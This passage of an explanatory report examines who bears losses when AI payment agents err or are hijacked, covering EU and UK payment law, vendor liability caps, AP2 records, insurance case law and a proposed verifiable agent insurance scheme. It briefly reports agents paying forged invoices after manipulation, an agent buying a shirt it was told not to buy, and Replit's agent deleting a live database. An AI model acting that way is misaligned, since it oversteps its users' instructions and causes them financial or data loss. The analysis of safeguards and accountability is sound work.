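The UK regulations are based on the EU's second Payment Services Directive, so an EU customer would face a similar argument over consent. The law firm Ashurst adds that a company whose agent starts payments from bank accounts may need a license as a payment initiation provider. If it does, the company would be regulated, which should make refunds easier for customers to get.

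The directive has no equivalent of the UK's APP refund scheme. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a new Payment Services Regulation, which would require banks to refund customers who are deceived by criminals posing as their own bank. That refund wouldn't cover a payment on a forged invoice from a box supplier. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the recipient's name matches the account number before a transfer. A bank that skips this check can be liable for a payment to the wrong account, but if the bank gave a warning and the agent ignored it, the business would probably bear the loss.

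The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that reaches the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can't exclude this liability by contract.

However, the directive covers only individuals, and only for injury, damage to property, and loss of data that they don't use for work. It doesn't cover stolen money alone, so neither the invoice business nor a household could use it to recover £940. It could help a family whose agent deleted their photographs, or someone who had an allergic reaction because a defective agent had changed a caterer's records.

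### Who should bear the loss?

One common approach is to place a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, with some allowance for who can afford it. For a forged invoice, that is often the customer. In the earlier example, the owner knows the suppliers best and could prevent nearly all of the loss by keeping a list of approved accounts, which would take about £67 worth of time a year. An owner who could always get a refund would have less reason to keep the list.

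Customers can't fix the weakness in the agent, but its maker could fix it once for everyone. Suppose 100,000 businesses use the same agent and each has an expected loss of £80 a year, or £8 million in total. An improvement that halved the success rate of attacks would save £4 million a year. If the maker had to pay for the losses, it might spend up to that amount each year on the improvement. It has less reason to spend the money if customers bear the losses.

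Banks can prevent some losses that neither the owner nor the maker can see coming. The bank that opened the criminal's account may notice that dozens of businesses have suddenly started paying into it. Banks can also absorb a £20,000 loss more easily than a small firm can. However, they don't see the invoices or the agent's instructions. Faulkner (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that banks can't reliably tell whether they are dealing with a customer or the customer's agent. If banks had to refund every mistake, more would probably refuse outside agents.

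There is a good case for making a merchant pay if it misled the agent, failed to deliver or ignored a limit it had agreed to check. The case is much weaker if the merchant was honest and the customer's agent misunderstood what the customer wanted. In the invoice example, the real box supplier did nothing to cause the loss and has still not been paid.

Darwinium, the company Faulkner runs, also asked the fraud and security leaders in its survey who is responsible when an agent's transaction goes wrong. The most common answer was the AI provider, at 39 percent, followed by the customer at 20 percent, the merchant at 14 percent and the bank at 11 percent. Many respondents work for banks and merchants, which would benefit if AI providers paid, so these answers aren't strong evidence of what would be fair.

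*When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), from the UK law firm Ashfords, argues that neither customers nor providers should bear every loss. People won't trust agents if customers bear the cost of every payment the software technically permits, and useful services may become too expensive if providers pay for every unexpected result.

A better rule might be for the bank to refund a small customer quickly, then recover the money from the company whose safeguard failed. Customers who had ignored agreed limits would bear some or all of the loss. UK law already works somewhat like this for payment initiation providers. Extending this approach to agent makers would work only if there was evidence of which safeguard failed and the makers could afford to pay.

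### What the maker's contract allows

Agent makers have so far agreed to pay very little. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a company that pays $100 a month could recover at most $1,200, whether its agent lost $2,000 or $200,000.

The company would still have to win its claim. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many consumers would sue agent providers over small losses. Legal fees could exceed the amount at stake, and many online services require arbitration and prevent customers from suing as a group. Some companies may pay out of goodwill. For example, after Replit's agent deleted a live database in 2025, the company's chief executive promised the user a refund.

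Larger customers can negotiate their contracts. Freshfields suggests that banks seek contracts that make agent developers share the losses. Ashfords warns that a single payment may involve an AI provider, an app, a bank, a merchant and several data suppliers, each with a contract that describes it as a minor intermediary. It recommends that the contracts specify who checks the customer's limits, who watches for suspicious payments, who keeps the records and who pays for losses.

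### What AP2's records can prove

A clear rule on liability is little use if nobody can establish what happened. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop has a valid order, the payment company has a valid charge and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to that instruction.

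AP2's signed mandates could settle many disputes like this, because they record the limits the user approved and what each company received. If the agent broke one of those limits, the records would show it.

The records can't show whether the user understood the conditions, or why the agent chose one product over another. In a dispute over the poor £95 shoes from the earlier example, a valid mandate could even hurt the customer's case, because it is good evidence of consent. Customers who sign broad conditions may find it harder to get a refund than those who sign narrow ones.

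AP2 also doesn't specify who bears a loss, how long companies must keep the records, or how a customer can get them. UK customers have up to 13 months to report an unauthorized payment, as long as they report it without undue delay after noticing it. If a shop deleted its records after six months, the evidence could be gone before the customer noticed the problem.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would help with part of this. It would generally require certain agents that act for users to record their actions as they happen, and would direct the US standards agency, NIST, to identify or develop ways to verify an agent's authority. Luitel notes that the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved. In the shirt example, the user might get a complete record from the agent's provider that still didn't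 match the shop's.

### What ordinary insurance covers

A business would probably claim first on its crime insurance, which often covers computer fraud and payments that criminals obtain by deception. The deception cover may have the same problem as the UK refund scheme, because many policies require an employee to have relied on the false instruction in good faith. Some also require the business to have confirmed new bank details by phone. If the agent paid the forged invoice without a call, the insurer could refuse the claim for that reason alone.

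Computer fraud cover usually requires the loss to result directly from the use of a computer. US courts have disagreed about what this means, even when a person made the payment. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled for American Tooling Center, a manufacturer that had sent about $834,000 to a criminal posing as one of its suppliers. In 2016 another appeals court had ruled against the oil company Apache, which had also paid a criminal after being given false bank details for a supplier. That court considered the fraudulent email only incidental to the loss.

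A third case is closer to a hijacked agent, because the criminals exploited an automated system. InComm, a prepaid card company, lost $11.4 million when callers used a flaw in its phone system to add the same money to cards several times. An appeals court ruled in 2018 that the callers had used a computer, but that the loss wasn't direct because several steps came between the calls and the money leaving. An insurer could make a similar argument about an agent that reads an invoice, checks a supplier record and later requests a payment.

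Cyber insurance mainly covers income lost while systems are down and the cost of responding to an attack and restoring data. It is therefore more useful when an agent deletes a database than when the agent pays a thief, although some policies include limited cover for stolen funds. Some insurers have clarified how their policies apply to AI. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added wording that covers both security failures caused by AI and fraudulent transfers brought about by deepfakes.

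Liability insurance pays claims that other people make against a business, so it wouldn't replace money stolen from the business. It would be relevant if the business's agent injured a customer or gave a client bad advice. Some insurers are withdrawing from AI liability. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI.

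Other companies sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla began selling cover for AI errors through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched the same year to audit and insure agents. Most of this insurance is for companies that sell or deploy AI and could face claims when it performs badly. A business that wants cover for theft by its own hijacked agent would need a policy that names that event.

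### Why the risk is hard to price

An insurer may not know which customers are careless. Suppose half of the businesses it covers keep a list of approved accounts and have an expected loss of £4 a year, while the other half have no list and an expected loss of £80. The insurer has to charge at least the average, £42. A careful owner may decide that £42 is too much to pay to cover an expected loss of £4 and cancel the policy. As careful owners leave, the price has to rise toward £80.

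Insurance can also make people less careful. An owner who knows the insurer will pay may stop maintaining the supplier list, or raise the agent's spending cap. Insurers can respond by making the customer pay the first part of each loss, or by requiring the list as a condition of cover. The second option should work fairly well for agents, because an insurer can inspect software settings more easily than an employee's habits. But the insurer would have to check the settings regularly, since an owner could loosen the limits the day after buying the policy.

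Flaws shared by many agents are a more serious problem, because one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once and selling more policies wouldn't spread the risk. Insurers usually limit what they will pay for a single event, or exclude the worst events. In 2023, Lloyd's began requiring cyber insurance policies to exclude the most destructive state-backed attacks. Similar exclusions for agents would make the insurance easier to price, but would leave customers without cover for the losses they could least afford.

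### Verifiable agent insurance

Hua and colleagues, a team at Carnegie Mellon University, propose that the agent's provider set aside money before anything goes wrong. Their system, verifiable agent insurance, pays a user a fixed amount if the agent breaks a specific promise. It works in five steps:

1. The provider makes a promise that software can check, such as never paying anyone outside an approved list. It sets the payout and deposits money in a smart contract on a blockchain. In one example, the deposit is 1 ether, a cryptocurrency, and each payout is 0.1 ether.

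2. As the agent works, software records each tool it uses, the details of the request and the result, along with any permission from the user. The full record stays with the provider.

3. After each action, the software sends the user a signed code calculated from the record so far. It also posts codes to the blockchain at intervals. If the provider later changes the record, it will no longer match the codes.

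4. A user who thinks the agent broke a promise files a claim and puts down a deposit of their own. The provider has three days to send the record to an independent verifier.

5. The verifier tests the record against the promise. If the agent broke it, the user gets the payout and their deposit back. If not, the provider keeps the user's deposit. The user also wins if the record is missing or altered.

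The last rule addresses a weakness in ordinary complaints, where the company that holds the evidence may benefit from losing it. The system costs less than 1 cent per session in blockchain fees. The researchers tested the whole process on a live blockchain with 16 claims.

Detection is less reliable. The average detection rates reported earlier (63.6 percent, or 79.8 percent with better records) depend heavily on one of the three benchmarks, AgentDojo, where the system detected more than 90 percent of successful attacks. Some promises in that benchmark closely matched the test, such as a ban on messages containing the exact phishing link used in the attack. On the other two benchmarks combined, the system found violations in only 18 percent of the relevant runs, or 59 percent with better records.

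The system also reported violations in 6.7 percent of the runs that had none, and with better records that figure was 7.4 percent. In one case, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and supplied her address. The system flagged the email because the address wasn't on its list of approved recipients.

A false positive rate near 7 percent could be expensive if real violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sessions contain a violation. With better records, the system would detect about 8 of them but also flag about 73 of the other 990 sessions, so roughly nine in ten flagged sessions would contain no violation. Users have to file a claim before anyone pays, which would reduce the number of wrong payouts. But a user who realized that the software would falsely report a violation could still claim the money.

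The system could cover the forged invoice if the provider had promised to pay only approved accounts. It wouldn't cover a payment to an approved supplier for boxes nobody ordered, because the provider would have kept its promise. It also can't determine whether a purchase was sensible, whether a message was defamatory, or which files a shell command deleted.

The payout is a fixed amount, paid only once per promise in each session, so a user who lost £20,000 would get the same as one who lost £20. If a shared flaw affected 1,000 users, a deposit of 1 ether would pay the first ten, and the others would have to wait for someone to add money. A dishonest provider could also trigger violations in its own sessions and take the deposit back before its customers filed claims. The researchers haven't worked out how large the deposit should be or how to price each promise.

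An authorization check could prevent many of the losses that the system can verify. If software can tell afterwards that an account wasn't on the approved list, it could usually have refused the payment. The deposit is therefore most useful when the provider controls the agent's safeguards and the customer can't inspect them, because the provider loses money if the safeguards fail.
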